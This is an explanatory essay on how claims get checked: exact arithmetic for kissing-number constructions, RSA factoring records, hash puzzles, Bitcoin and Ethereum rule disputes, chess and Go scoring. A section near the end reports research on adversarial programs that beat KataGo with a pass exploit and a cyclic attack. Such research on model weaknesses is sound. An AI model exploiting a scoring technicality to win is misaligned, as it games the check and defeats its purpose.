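The *kissing number* in a given dimension is the largest number of equal spheres that can all touch a central one without overlapping. In three dimensions it is 12, and integer arithmetic is enough to show that 12 spheres fit. With the central sphere at the origin, the other centers can be the 12 points that have one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1, such as (1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1). Each point has squared length 2, so two of these spheres don't overlap if the inner product of their centers (multiply matching coordinates and add) is at most half of that, which is 1. The 66 pairs give only 1, 0, −1 and −2, so they all pass. Pairs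 that give exactly 1 correspond to spheres that touch each other, and rounding the coordinates could put their computed inner products slightly above or below the limit.

The best known arrangement in 11 dimensions had 593 spheres when EinsteinArena took up the problem. According to Together AI's *EinsteinArena* (2026), an agent submitted a promising construction on 8 April 2026, but some of its spheres overlapped slightly. Other agents spent hours reducing the overlaps until they were too small for double precision to measure, and the organizers had to improve the checker overnight, ending up with 80 digits of precision.

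An agent named KawaiiCorgi used more digits of precision to reduce the measured overlap between spheres to about 10^−50, but any overlap breaks the rule. The agent then noticed that most of the inner products were close to small integers, such as −2, 0 or 1, and adjusted the arrangement to make them exact. This gave 594 spheres with no overlap, and further work along these lines brought the number to 604. The agent didn't have to justify the rounding, because a checker could test the new arrangement without knowing how it was found.

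*New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32-35 and 37-39* (2026) uses exact integers throughout. A brute-force program, written separately from the search code, tested every pair of points, up to 2.96 × 10^11 pairs in dimension 39. In dimension 38 the program replaces each of 14 coordinates y with two copies of y/√2, which preserves all lengths and angles and lets the points be written in integers. Some of those integers are around 10^17. Computer arithmetic on integers is exact only while the numbers fit in their format, and the products of these integers would overflow the usual 64-bit format, which stops at about 9.2 × 10^18, so the program uses 128 bits.

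### When exact numbers are out of reach

An arrangement of spheres gives a lower bound on the kissing number. To prove an upper bound, mathematicians have to rule out every larger arrangement, usually starting with floating-point calculations. *Improving the semidefinite programming bound for the kissing number* (2016) warns that a solver's raw output probably violates some of the constraints and so may not prove anything. *Interval arithmetic* solves this problem by replacing each number with lower and upper limits that are certain to enclose it. If √2 lies between 1.41 and 1.42, its square lies between 1.9881 and 2.0164. That proves the square is greater than 1.9, but even narrower limits would never prove that it is exactly 2. Interval arithmetic therefore suits inequalities that hold by some margin.

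Some problems don't yet have an exact tool. The 2026 paper *Automating Idealness Proofs for Binary Programs with Application to Rectangle Packing* calls its own tolerance and those of its commercial solver "glaring holes" in its computational proofs. Exact solvers exist for simpler kinds of optimization problem, but not for the quadratic kind the proofs need. A smaller tolerance doesn't help, because the solver can then more easily accept a false solution within the leeway of its own rounding.

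A calculation can give the same answer when rerun with more digits and still be wrong. *The Elusive Relatively K-Unstable Delzant Octagon* (2026) reports a computer search for an eight-sided polygon with a particular kind of geometric instability. The search produced candidates, and its results were stable when the precision changed. But none of the candidates passed a symbolic check that used exact fractions converted from the stored decimals.

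Rounding can also hide a solution that exists. The equations 0.1a + 0.3b = 0 and a + 3b = 0 have the solution a = 3, b = −1. A standard test for a nonzero solution is whether 0.1 × 3 − 0.3 × 1 equals 0. It does, but double precision gives about 5.6 × 10^−17, so a program that checks for exactly 0 will report that there is no nonzero solution. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) describes a larger case of this mistake. AI-generated code that was supposed to be exact contained a floating-point division and wrongly reported "no solution" at every size it tried. The researchers found this and their other errors by comparing results with independently known values rather than by reading the code.

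### Faulty machines and repeated runs

Correct code can give wrong answers on a faulty chip. In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, was adding up the reciprocals of twin primes (primes that differ by 2) on several computers. One with Intel's new Pentium processor gave a different result from the rest. He traced the difference to the chip's floating-point division, where Intel had left five entries out of a lookup table. In the best-known example, the chip computed 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Multiplying the chip's answer by 3,145,727 exposes the error, because the product misses 4,195,835 by 256.

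Intel estimated that the Pentium's division flaw would affect one in nine billion random divisions, so spot checks were unlikely to find it. Thomas Nicely noticed the error because he used different kinds of computers. Repeating the calculation on another flawed Pentium would have given the same wrong answer.

The Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, a volunteer project, uses exact arithmetic to look for primes of the form 2^p − 1. Its classic test starts with 4, then repeatedly squares the number, subtracts 2 and keeps the remainder after division by 2^p − 1. For an odd prime p, 2^p − 1 is prime exactly when the remainder after p − 2 rounds is 0. For 2^5 − 1 = 31, the sequence is 4, 14, 8, 0, so 31 is prime.

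At the sizes the project tests, the test takes tens of millions of rounds on numbers with millions of digits. One flipped bit spoils every later round, and the final remainder will almost certainly not be 0. A hardware fault is therefore much more likely to make the test miss a prime than report a false one. For years the project had a second computer repeat each test and compared the final remainders. The second run starts from a shifted version of the number, so even the same software on the same kind of chip works with different digits.

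The software does these multiplications in floating point because that is faster. Each piece of the true result is a whole number, so rounding each computed piece to the nearest whole number gives an exact answer as long as the accumulated error stays below one half.

Since 2020 most of the project's tests have produced a certificate that another computer can check in a small fraction of the time the test took. These checks have largely replaced full second runs, but the project still repeats the whole calculation when a test points to a new prime. In October 2024 a graphics processor in Dublin flagged 2^136,279,841 − 1 as probably prime, and the project announced the discovery only after different programs on different hardware had confirmed it.

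## What makes a cryptographic puzzle easy to check, and can its verdict be overruled?

Confirming a new Mersenne prime means repeating a long computation, but a solution to a cryptographic puzzle can be checked quickly. Cryptographers choose a calculation that is quick to do and, as far as anyone knows, very slow to undo, and publish its result. The solver has to work backwards from that result, and anyone can check the solution by putting it through the original calculation.

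In 1991 RSA Laboratories published a list of such puzzles. Each is a large number that the company made by multiplying two secret primes, and the challenge is to find the primes. RSA encryption relies on this being difficult. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier explains in *Entries Tagged "RSA"* (2026), a page of his blog posts, that outsiders announce "breakthroughs" against such systems several times a year, and that the challenge forces them to prove their claims. In a 2021 paper, Claus Schnorr announced a factoring method that he said "destroys the RSA cryptosystem", but the paper included no record factorization. Schneier later noted that the method works on small numbers but fails on larger ones.

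### One multiplication

Lenstra (1996), in *Factorization of RSA-130*, announced that his team had split a 130-digit challenge number into these two factors:

39685999459597454290161126162883786067576449112810064832555157243

45534498646735972188403686897274408864356301263205069600999044599

To check the claim, a grader multiplies the two factors and compares the product with RSA-130. On paper, that takes 65 × 65 = 4,225 single-digit multiplications, plus the additions. Checking only the last six digits is easier, because they depend only on the last six digits of each factor. Here 157,243 × 44,599 = 7,012,880,557, and RSA-130 also ends in 880557. This match doesn't prove the claim, but a mismatch would have refuted it.

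Finding the factors took months. The team used the number field sieve, which looks for two squares whose difference is a multiple of the number to be factored. For 391 this is easy, because 391 = 20² − 3² = (20 − 3)(20 + 3) = 17 × 23. For RSA-130 the team built the squares from millions of smaller relations, some sent by anonymous volunteers on the web. A supercomputer then spent 67.5 processor-hours finding combinations that might work. Each combination took another 49.5 hours to try, and the third produced the factors. If a volunteer had sent in nonsense, the search could at worst have failed, because multiplying false factors would not have given RSA-130.

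Multiplying the factors doesn't show that they are prime. If a challenge asked for the prime factors of 7,429, the answer 19 × 391 would have the right product but be wrong, because 391 is 17 × 23. This matters less for RSA-130, because a number has only one prime factorization. If RSA Laboratories made RSA-130 by multiplying two primes, any two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to it must be those primes.

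A grader who doesn't want to rely on the company can test whether the numbers are prime. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then a^(p−1) leaves remainder 1 when divided by p, so any other remainder proves that p is composite. Some composite numbers, such as 561, also leave remainder 1 for every a that shares no factor with them. The stricter Miller–Rabin test detects any odd composite for at least three quarters of the values of a, so a composite has less than one chance in a trillion of passing with 20 random choices. Two graders who draw different values could still reach different verdicts.

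A certificate removes even that possibility. The number 5, for example, is one certificate that 23 is prime. Dividing 5^22 by 23 leaves a remainder of 1, while 5^11 leaves 22 and 5^2 leaves 2. Since 2 and 11 are the only primes that divide 22, these results show that 5^22 leaves 1 and no lower power of 5 does, which can happen only if 23 is prime. A certificate for a large prime must also prove, in the same way, that the primes used in this argument are prime.

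### The records of September 2026

The record had stood since February 2020, when researchers factored RSA-250. UC San Diego's *New record set for cryptographic challenge* gives the number's length as 829 binary digits. The computation would have taken a single processor core roughly 2,700 years.

On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number on X with the words "divides RSA-260". RSA-260 is an 862-bit number. Lu attributed the result to "good old paper and pencil", and Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* reported that he had seemingly not used AI, but mentioned conflicting accounts. Anyone could check the claim without knowing how Lu found his number, by dividing RSA-260 by it and seeing that nothing was left over. Cook's *New RSA number factored* printed both factors for readers to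 multiply, and PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026) lists the larger one as prime.

Lu's technical account followed on 9 September. As Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* summarises it, Cognition's Devin coding agents helped adapt existing open-source software to graphics processors and tune it. The method was still the number field sieve. The computation used about 4,900 processor-days and cost an estimated $414,000.

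Sixteen days after Lu's post, the record rose to 896 bits. Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, set it using Claude and up to 2,048 graphics chips, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026). Readers can accept either factorization without trusting Lu, Weis, their employers or the AI agents, but they depend on the finders' own accounts for the costs and for how much the agents contributed.

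A factorization also doesn't show how safe longer keys are. Cook estimates that breaking a 2048-bit key, the minimum size now recommended, would take roughly ten billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260. In late November, Elon Musk repeated a rumour that an AI lab had broken a key of that size, and Germany's federal cybersecurity agency began looking into the claim. Publishing the two factors of the 2048-bit challenge number would have proved the ability at once, but their absence proved little because someone with that ability might keep it secret. An attacker may also not need to factor the key. Schneier describes a method for forging 1024-bit RSA signatures without finding the primes, although it works only on signatures that lack the usual formatting.

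### One hash

A different kind of puzzle uses a *hash function*, which turns a message of any length into a fixed number of bits called a *digest*. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits. The same message always has the same digest, but changing one character gives a digest that looks unrelated. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a digest to a message. The puzzle is to find a message whose digest, read as a number, is below a target.

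One example adds a counter to the end of the text "Hello, world!". With a target of 2^240, the digest must begin with 16 zero bits. The counters from 0 to 4249 all fail. The digest of "Hello, world!4250" begins 0000c3af in hexadecimal. Each hexadecimal character stands for four bits, so the four leading zeros make 16 zero bits and the message passes.

If digests behave like random numbers, each try has a probability p = 1/2^k of giving at least k leading zero bits. Let E be the average number of tries. The solver makes one try and, with probability 1 − p, is back at the start, so

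E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p = 2^k.

For 16 bits the average is 65,536 tries, so success on try 4,251 was lucky. Each additional zero bit doubles the solver's expected work, while the grader still computes one digest. Earlier failures don't reduce the expected number of tries remaining. After 2^k tries, about 37 per cent of solvers will still be searching, and on average they will need another 2^k.

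The digital currency Bitcoin uses these puzzles to decide who adds the next *block* of transactions to its public ledger. The people who compete to solve them, called miners, earn new bitcoins for each block they add. Bitcoin applies SHA-256 twice to a short header that summarises the block. The first block's digest begins with 43 zero bits, although the target required only 32. Such a solution is usually called *proof of work*, but the proof is only statistical, because a miner who succeeded on the first try would pass the same check as one who had run a warehouse of machines for a week.

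### When has an attack broken a standard?

On 30 November 2026 the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi posted the digest of an unpublished Anthropic paper's title to show that he had seen the paper. Freedom Bunker reports that less than an hour later Michael Debono posted a title with the same digest. Anyone could confirm the match, but it didn't show whether the paper was correct or how important it was.

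Anthropic released the paper that evening with three others. They concern lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two US cryptographic standards designed to withstand quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices with extra structure. An internal Claude model had found a quantum algorithm that solves some of these problems in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

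The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, published an assessment the same day. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* reports that Anthropic had shown the results to several members on 16 November. The panel found that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need far fewer operations, but they are also impractical. The new algorithm gains its advantage as the size n of each structural block in the lattice grows, but the standards keep n at 256 and increase security by using more blocks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* quotes the panel's conclusion that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards" (NIST is the US agency that issues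 them).

The panel also expects someone to improve the attack soon, and leaves open whether improvements could ever threaten the standards in use. Other readers judged the same papers differently. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Mert Mumtaz, who runs a cryptocurrency infrastructure firm, in its title. Kobeissi called the result very significant. Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices, while NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its standards, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*.

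These people could all accept the theorem. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that even a formally verified proof does not necessarily establish the security implications people attach to it. Part of the disagreement is over how to define "broken". The standards were not broken if the word means that an attack beats the best earlier ones at the sizes in use, but there is a case for saying they were if it is enough that a problem behind them becomes easier at enormous sizes. A stated definition would help, but a bank deciding which system to install also needs a forecast of how far the attack will improve.

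Estimating how much computation an attack needs also takes expertise. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* cites the security engineer Keegan Ryan, who said that such findings are hard to verify because the machines they target don't exist yet. Even errors in the mathematics can take time to find. In April 2024 Yilei Chen claimed a much faster quantum attack on lattices, and TechTarget's *RSAC panel debates confidence in post-quantum cryptography* reports that experts needed eight days to find the mistake. Anyone with a computer could catch a false factor of RSA-260 in seconds.

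### Blocks that the software accepted

A Bitcoin block must have a small enough digest, and its transactions must follow the currency's rules. For example, a transaction can't pay out more than it takes in. Thousands of computers, called *nodes*, check the transactions against these rules.

On 15 August 2010, block 74638 included a transaction that took in half a bitcoin and paid about 92.2 billion bitcoins to each of two addresses. Bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, had announced in January 2009 that there would only be 21 million. The software counted in hundred-millionths of a bitcoin and stored totals as signed 64-bit integers, so totals of 2^63 or more wrapped around to negative numbers. The two payments added up to 2^64 − 1,000,000 units, which the software read as −1,000,000, or minus one hundredth of a bitcoin. That was less than the half bitcoin coming in, so the nodes accepted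 the block.

The programmer Jeff Garzik pointed out the strange block on the Bitcoin forum, and Nakamoto released a correction within hours. Miners who installed it ignored the block and extended the ledger from the block before it. Nodes follow whichever valid branch contains the most work, so when the new branch overtook the old one at block 74691, even nodes without the correction switched to it. This removed the extra 184 billion bitcoins from the ledger, and miners on the losing branch lost their rewards for about 50 blocks. The checker had wrongly accepted the block, and people had to intervene to bring the ledger back in line with the specification.

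The split of March 2013 had no such rule to settle it. Bitcoin's version 0.8 had replaced the database that earlier versions used to store the ledger. On the night of 11–12 March, a miner produced a block with an unusually large number of transaction inputs. Version 0.8 accepted it, but some older nodes rejected it because the old database could lock only a limited number of records at once, and the block exceeded that limit. The developer Gavin Andresen's post-mortem, Bitcoin Improvement Proposal 50, explains that the limit had become an unintended rule about which blocks were valid. The number of locks needed could vary from node to node, so even two nodes running the same old version could give different verdicts.

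About 60 per cent of the mining power was on the version 0.8 branch, so the split would not have resolved on its own. Two large mining pools, BTC Guild and Slush, went back to version 0.7, which gave the older branch the majority. Once that branch had overtaken the other, the version 0.8 nodes switched to it too. During the split, someone spent the same bitcoins twice, apparently as an experiment. Andresen's post-mortem describes the rejected block as valid, so under the specification the version 0.8 branch should have won. But the two versions gave different verdicts on the block, and the developers and pool operators chose the branch that everyone's software could follow. Version 0.8.1 then rejected similar blocks until 15 May to give people time to upgrade.

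### A theft that followed the rules

Ethereum, another digital currency network, also runs programs that hold and pay out its currency, ether. One of them, The DAO, was an investment fund that raised about 12 million ether, worth roughly $150 million, in spring 2016. When an investor withdrew, its program sent the ether before reducing the investor's recorded balance. On 17 June an attacker exploited this flaw with a program that requested another withdrawal each time it received ether, so The DAO kept paying out against the same balance. The attacker took about 3.6 million ether.

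Every node that ran The DAO's program got the result that Ethereum's specification required, so the check on transactions had worked. But the program held the stolen ether in a separate account for several weeks before the attacker could spend it, which gave people time to argue about what to do.

Most of the community wanted to undo the theft, and they overruled both the specification and the checker to do it. In a vote weighted by holdings of ether, more than 85 per cent were in favour. Developers then released software that made a one-time exception to the rules. At block 1,920,000, on 20 July 2016, it moved about 12 million ether from accounts connected with The DAO into a program from which investors could reclaim their money. The Ethereum Foundation called this an "irregular state change" in its announcement.

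Some Ethereum users refused to install the new software, and each version rejected the other's blocks, so the old ledger continued as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker kept the ether. In both Bitcoin cases, one group's software would accept either branch, so the network could reunite once the other group's branch was ahead.

### Is the code the rule?

The attacker's defenders could cite The DAO's terms, under which the code on the blockchain controlled and no other document could add to or change what it set out. In an open letter published the next day, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that the withdrawals had merely used a feature of the code. Supporters of Ethereum Classic could object to the reversal without admiring the attacker, because they had joined a system in which no majority was supposed to be able to take back a completed payment. Making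 an exception for a sympathetic case also makes it harder to refuse the next one.

Each reversal relied on a rule outside the code. In 2010 it was the announced limit of 21 million. In 2013 it was the aim of keeping one shared ledger, and following the code couldn't have settled the matter because two versions of the code gave conflicting results. In 2016 it was the ordinary view that emptying other people's accounts by exploiting a programming mistake is theft. Even calling something a bug requires a standard outside the program, because if the code were the whole specification, the 184 billion bitcoins would have been as legitimate as any others.

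A defender can answer that the real rule is whatever software people choose to run, so nobody overruled anything. That roughly describes how these networks operate, but a defender who says it concedes the point in dispute, since no program can check which software people ought to choose. Still, the defenders' complaint is much stronger against the Ethereum decision than against the 2010 correction, because Nakamoto had published the limit of 21 million bitcoins before anyone broke it, whereas Ethereum's exception came after the theft and applied only to that case.

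Throughout, no one disputed the hash puzzles. The blocks that Bitcoin's miners abandoned in 2010 and 2013 still have digests below their targets, and anyone with a copy can check them.

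## Do the rules of a game always say who won?

Chess players can tell whether a position is checkmate without holding a vote, as the Ethereum community did over the stolen ether. The International Chess Federation's Laws of Chess (FIDE, 2022) define checkmate as a position in which a player's king is under attack and the player has no legal move. Players may never leave their own king under attack, so a grader can test for checkmate by trying every move the player's pieces could make and checking whether the king is still under attack after each one.

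In the shortest possible chess game ending in checkmate, White opens with pawn moves to f3 and g4, and Black replies with a pawn to e5 and the queen to h4. The queen now attacks White's king on e1 along a diagonal. Ignoring the check, White has 19 moves: 13 with pawns, three with knights, two with a bishop and one with the king. None of them captures the queen or blocks the diagonal, and the king's only free square, f2, is on the same diagonal. Black has therefore won, which any program with a correct move generator will confirm.

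To confirm checkmate in chess, the grader needs slightly more than a picture of the board. When a pawn advances two squares, an enemy pawn beside it may capture it *en passant*, as if it had advanced one square, but only on the next move. That capture may be the only way out of check, so the grader has to know what the last move was. It must also have been legal, because an illegal move can't end the game.

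### When the clock runs out

In most chess competitions, each player has limited time. Under Article 6.9 of the Laws, a player who runs out of time loses, but the game is a draw if the opponent "cannot checkmate the player's king by any possible series of legal moves".

The series may include terrible moves by the player who ends up in checkmate, because it counts even if the two players would have to cooperate to get there. Chess players call such a series a *helpmate*. It is a certificate that anyone can check by playing through the moves. Proving that no helpmate exists is harder, as with proving that a SAT formula has no solution.

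Ambrona (2022) reports in *A Practical Algorithm for Chess Unwinnability* that chess players considered the general problem intractable, so online servers did not apply the rule rigorously. They used simpler tests based on which pieces were left. For example, a lone king can never give checkmate, so running out of time against one is a draw. These tests are quick but ignore where the pieces stand.

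Ambrona wrote a program that looks for a helpmate and, if it can't find one, tries to prove that none exists. In a first test, reported on the forum of the free chess server Lichess, Ambrona ran it on 5 million games that one player had won on time and found that 319 should have been draws. By November 2025, the Lichess database held more than 7.3 billion games. *D3-Chess* counts 184,936 wrongly decided games among them, or about 25 per million. The first test gave a higher rate, 64 per million, because it included only games decided on time.

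The count covers only wins on time that should have been draws. It leaves out any draws that the server awarded although a helpmate existed. It also leaves out resignations, although the Laws make the same exception when a player resigns and the opponent could never have given checkmate.

Whether these results are mistakes depends on which rule the players were using. FIDE's Laws cover only games played over the board, so a website can adopt a different rule. If it announced that it would consider only the remaining pieces, and did so, its results would be correct under its own rule even where they conflicted with Article 6.9.

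Computing time is no longer much of a reason to use a simpler rule. Version 3 of the program, *CHA-Solver*, takes an average of 33 microseconds per position and just under a second at worst, according to its documentation. It can stop without a verdict if it reaches its search limit. Ambrona's paper describes the original algorithm as complete, meaning that it always finds an answer eventually. The documentation for version 3 makes a weaker claim, because the program has settled every known legal position but nobody has proved that it will settle all legal positions.

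### A wall of pawns

The program supplies a helpmate when it reports that a position is winnable, but when it reports that a position is unwinnable, a reader usually has to trust the software. In one Lichess game from the documentation, however, a short argument is enough. White ran out of time in this position:

| | King | Bishop | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | f3 | f5 | a6, b5, c4, e4, g4 |
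| Black | f6 | f8 | a7, b6, c5, e5, g5 |

Lichess recorded a win for Black, but Black can never give checkmate from here, even with White's help.

Every pawn stands directly in front of an enemy pawn, so none can advance. White's bishop and pawns are all on light squares, and Black's are all on dark ones. Bishops always stay on the same colour, and so do pawns when they capture, so no bishop or pawn can ever capture an enemy bishop or pawn. The pawns also guard every square where a king might cross to the other side, so the wall of pawns is permanent.

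On White's side of the wall, Black can attack only dark squares. If White's king is in check, it must be on a dark square, and it can escape unless White's own pieces occupy every neighbouring light square. A king on a1 has two such squares, a2 and b1, and White's bishop can occupy only one. Anywhere else the king can go, at least three neighbouring light squares are free of pawns, so the bishop cannot fill them all.

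White, however, could still give checkmate if Black cooperated. Black's king would walk to a8 and Black's bishop to b8, and White's bishop would then give check from c6. The king couldn't move to a7 or b8, where its own pieces stand, or to b7, which White's pawn on a6 guards. If Black had instead run out of time on the next move, White would have deserved the win. A rule that only counted pieces would treat the two players alike, because each has a king, a bishop and five pawns.

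### Counting points in Go

In the board game Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 × 19. They capture enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to them. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever has the higher score wins. Under *area scoring*, which Chinese players use, a player scores one point for each of her stones on the board and each empty point they surround. Under *territory scoring*, which is usual in Japan and Korea, she scores one point for each empty point she surrounds and each stone she has captured. According to teaching notes from the University of Alberta, the two methods differ by at most one point in most games.

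Before counting the score in Go, the players normally remove *dead* stones, which are still on the board but couldn't avoid capture if play went on. Recognizing them takes skill, because a player has to foresee how the fight would end. If the players can't agree, they play on or ask a referee.

The Alberta notes have an example on a tiny board of six points:

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | White | Black | empty |
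| 1 | empty | Black | empty |

Suppose both players pass here and use area scoring. If they count the board as it stands, Black has two stones and the two points in column c, and White has one stone. The point a1 touches both colours and belongs to neither player, so Black wins by 3. If they agree that White's stone is dead, they remove it, and Black wins by 6.

Black could avoid having to agree by playing at a1 and capturing the stone. Under area scoring this also gives 6 points, because the new stone is worth as much as the empty point it fills. Under territory scoring Black loses a point by capturing. If the players agree that the stone is dead, Black has four empty points and one captured stone, which makes 5 points. If Black captures it and White passes, Black has only three empty points and the captured stone, which makes 4. A player using territory scoring would therefore rather agree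 that stones are dead than capture them.

Tromp and Taylor's *The game of Go* gives ten short rules that remove the need for players to agree on which stones are dead. After two consecutive passes, every stone on the board counts. An empty point belongs to Black if every path from it through neighbouring empty points leads only to black stones, and likewise for White. A program can follow these paths without being able to play well. A player who thinks that an enemy stone is dead has to capture it before the game ends.

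As a practical shortcut, Tromp and Taylor let players agree after two passes on which stones to remove. If the players don't agree, the game ends after four passes with the board as it stands. The ten rules also leave out clocks, ambiguous placements of stones and other matters that Tromp and Taylor class as "rules about playing the game". The British Go Association's *Comparison of Some Go Rules* describes the Tromp–Taylor rules as not widely used.

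Territory scoring needs more rules to be equally mechanical. The developers of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, wrote a version for games between computers, which have no referee. When the normal game ends, two clean-up phases follow. In the second, players receive a point for each move, so they can capture dead stones without losing points. Ordinary moves then settle every dispute. In a few rare positions the score differs from the one under Japanese rules, because the developers slightly changed the specification to make the check neutral.

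### A win by passing

In 2022 this difference between human and computer scoring led to a dispute over who had won a series of games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, which uses a neural network to suggest moves and a search to look ahead from them. Their program, the adversary, played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could consult that copy's network while choosing its moves.

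Their first adversary could be beaten by human amateurs, yet it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, which is about as strong as a top-100 European player. Training the adversary took only 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

The adversary surrounds a small corner of the board and scatters weak stones over the rest, which KataGo dominates. KataGo could easily capture most of these stones, but it passes instead, and the adversary then passes too, ending the game. Under Tromp–Taylor rules, the adversary gets the points in its corner. The empty points around its scattered stones touch both colours, so KataGo gets nothing for them, and the adversary wins.

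Many Go players who saw the final positions concluded that KataGo had won. In a game between humans, the scattered stones would be considered dead. If their owner disputed this, play would resume and KataGo would capture them. Critics therefore objected that the researchers had won on a technicality, under a scoring rule that people rarely use. Some suggested that KataGo passed early because its developers had built it to play by human rules.

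Wang and colleagues replied that they had switched off KataGo's options for more human-like play and had used rules that were part of its training. KataGo trained under many sets of rules, and its network received the current set as an input so that it could adjust its play. The disputed games used a modified version of Tromp–Taylor that automatically removes dead stones only if the opponent couldn't capture the groups around them even with an unlimited number of moves in a row. KataGo's groups in those games didn't meet this condition.

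It is less clear how much KataGo was trained on these rules. The researchers write that modified Tromp–Taylor was at least as common in the training data as any other setting and more common than some. In a footnote, they cite an estimate by KataGo's developer that its share was "a few %". The share rises to between 10 and 20 per cent if it includes rules that differ only in ways that don't matter here.

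KataGo's behaviour with search also supports the researchers. According to their web page *Pass attack*, the trick stops working once KataGo looks even a little way ahead. With a small search of eight positions per move, KataGo still lost about 88 per cent of the games, but only to an adversary that could simulate its choices exactly. If KataGo had been following human rules, a longer search would have given it no reason to stop passing, so the early pass looks more like a mistake by the network under the rules it had been given.

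That answers the suggestion that KataGo was playing a different game, but it doesn't make the result more interesting to someone who wants to know which program is better at Go as people play it. Everyone in the dispute could count the points under Tromp–Taylor rules and get the same total. They disagreed about whether those rules should decide the winner.

### An attack that works under any scoring

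Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until its only remaining moves were inside its own secure territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version, so they trained a new adversary, which found a different weakness.

The new adversary uses a *cyclic attack*, in which it leads KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring and then captures the whole group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The critics' objection about scoring doesn't apply to this attack, because the captured stones leave the board and nobody has to agree that they are dead. The loss is also large enough to decide the game under either way of counting.

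Searching more positions helps KataGo against the cyclic attack but doesn't stop it. When KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than any human, the adversary won 95.7 per cent of 1,052 games against the defended version. Even with 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo without the defence lost 72 per cent of 50 games.

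People can learn the adversary's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied its games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a highly ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat any opponent.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The old adversary's results gradually got worse, until it won none of 50 games against one of the newer networks. After more training, the adversary won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was now searching 4,096 positions per move. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, a 2024 follow-up by Tom Tseng and others from the group, tested three kinds of defence,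 and newly trained adversaries beat all of them.

KataGo is still strong enough to beat professionals in ordinary games. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat it two games to one, but he had a two-stone head start. In the Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026), he said he couldn't claim that he could consistently win even with that advantage. The adversary's wins against KataGo are valid under any scoring rule, but they don't show that the adversary is a good Go player, because it loses to amateurs.

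### Two points for a misplaced stone

In the January 2025 final of the LG Cup, a major international Go tournament, penalties mattered more to the result than any count of the board. Ke Jie of China and Byun Sang-il of South Korea were playing a best-of-three match under South Korean rules, and Ke had won the first game.

In November 2024, the Korea Baduk Association (*baduk* is Korean for Go) began requiring players to put captured stones on the lid of their stone container. A player who failed to do so received a warning and lost two points, and a second warning meant losing the game. In Global Times' *‘Rule violation’ leads to loss for Chinese Go player Ke Jie*, the former Chinese champion Meng Tailing explains that Korean and Japanese players add captured stones to the score at the end. An opponent who can see the stones can estimate the score during the game. Captured stones don't count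 under Chinese area scoring, so Chinese players don't need to track them.

In the second game, Ke didn't put a captured stone on the lid at move 18 and lost two points. He did the same at move 80 and lost the game. In the third game, the referee penalized him again. Ke objected that the referee had stopped play while Byun was considering a difficult move, which gave Byun extra time to think. He asked for a rematch, and when the organizers refused, he withdrew. Byun won the title by two games to one, although neither of the games he won was played to the end.

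The Chinese Weiqi Association, which governs Go in China, rejected the result. According to Global Times, it complained mainly that the referee had intervened at the wrong moment and disrupted the game. During the second game, Chinese officials had also argued that the rule set no deadline for putting a stone on the lid. Meng pointed out that the rule took effect after the tournament began.

The Korean association apologized five days after the third game. Xinhua's *South Korea's Go association apologizes over disputed rules* (2025) reports that the association noted it had announced the rule in advance but conceded that Chinese players may not have had enough time to get used to it. On 3 February the association abolished automatic defeat for repeated violations, according to Global Times' *South Korea's Go association revises disputed rules after January’s controversy* (2025). Under the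 revised rule, Ke's second misplaced stone would not have ended the second game.

### Hart's scorer

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used games to explain how judges can have the last word and still be wrong. In chapter VII of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a game whose players keep score themselves by applying a scoring rule honestly. To settle disputes, they appoint a scorer whose rulings are final. The scoring rule stays the same, and the scorer has a duty to apply it as well as he can, so a final ruling can still be mistaken. A player who claims a point is still applying the rule herself, not predicting what the scorer will decide.

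Hart contrasts this with a game he calls "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer chooses. There the scorer can't make a mistake, because the players have no other rule to compare his rulings with. Hart accepts that an ordinary scoring rule has borderline cases in which the scorer must choose, but it also has clear cases in which he isn't free to ignore the rule. If he often ignored it, and the players went along with him, they would no longer be playing the same game. Shiner notes that Hart takes the same view of judges, who have some discretion but not so much that law becomes scorer's discretion.

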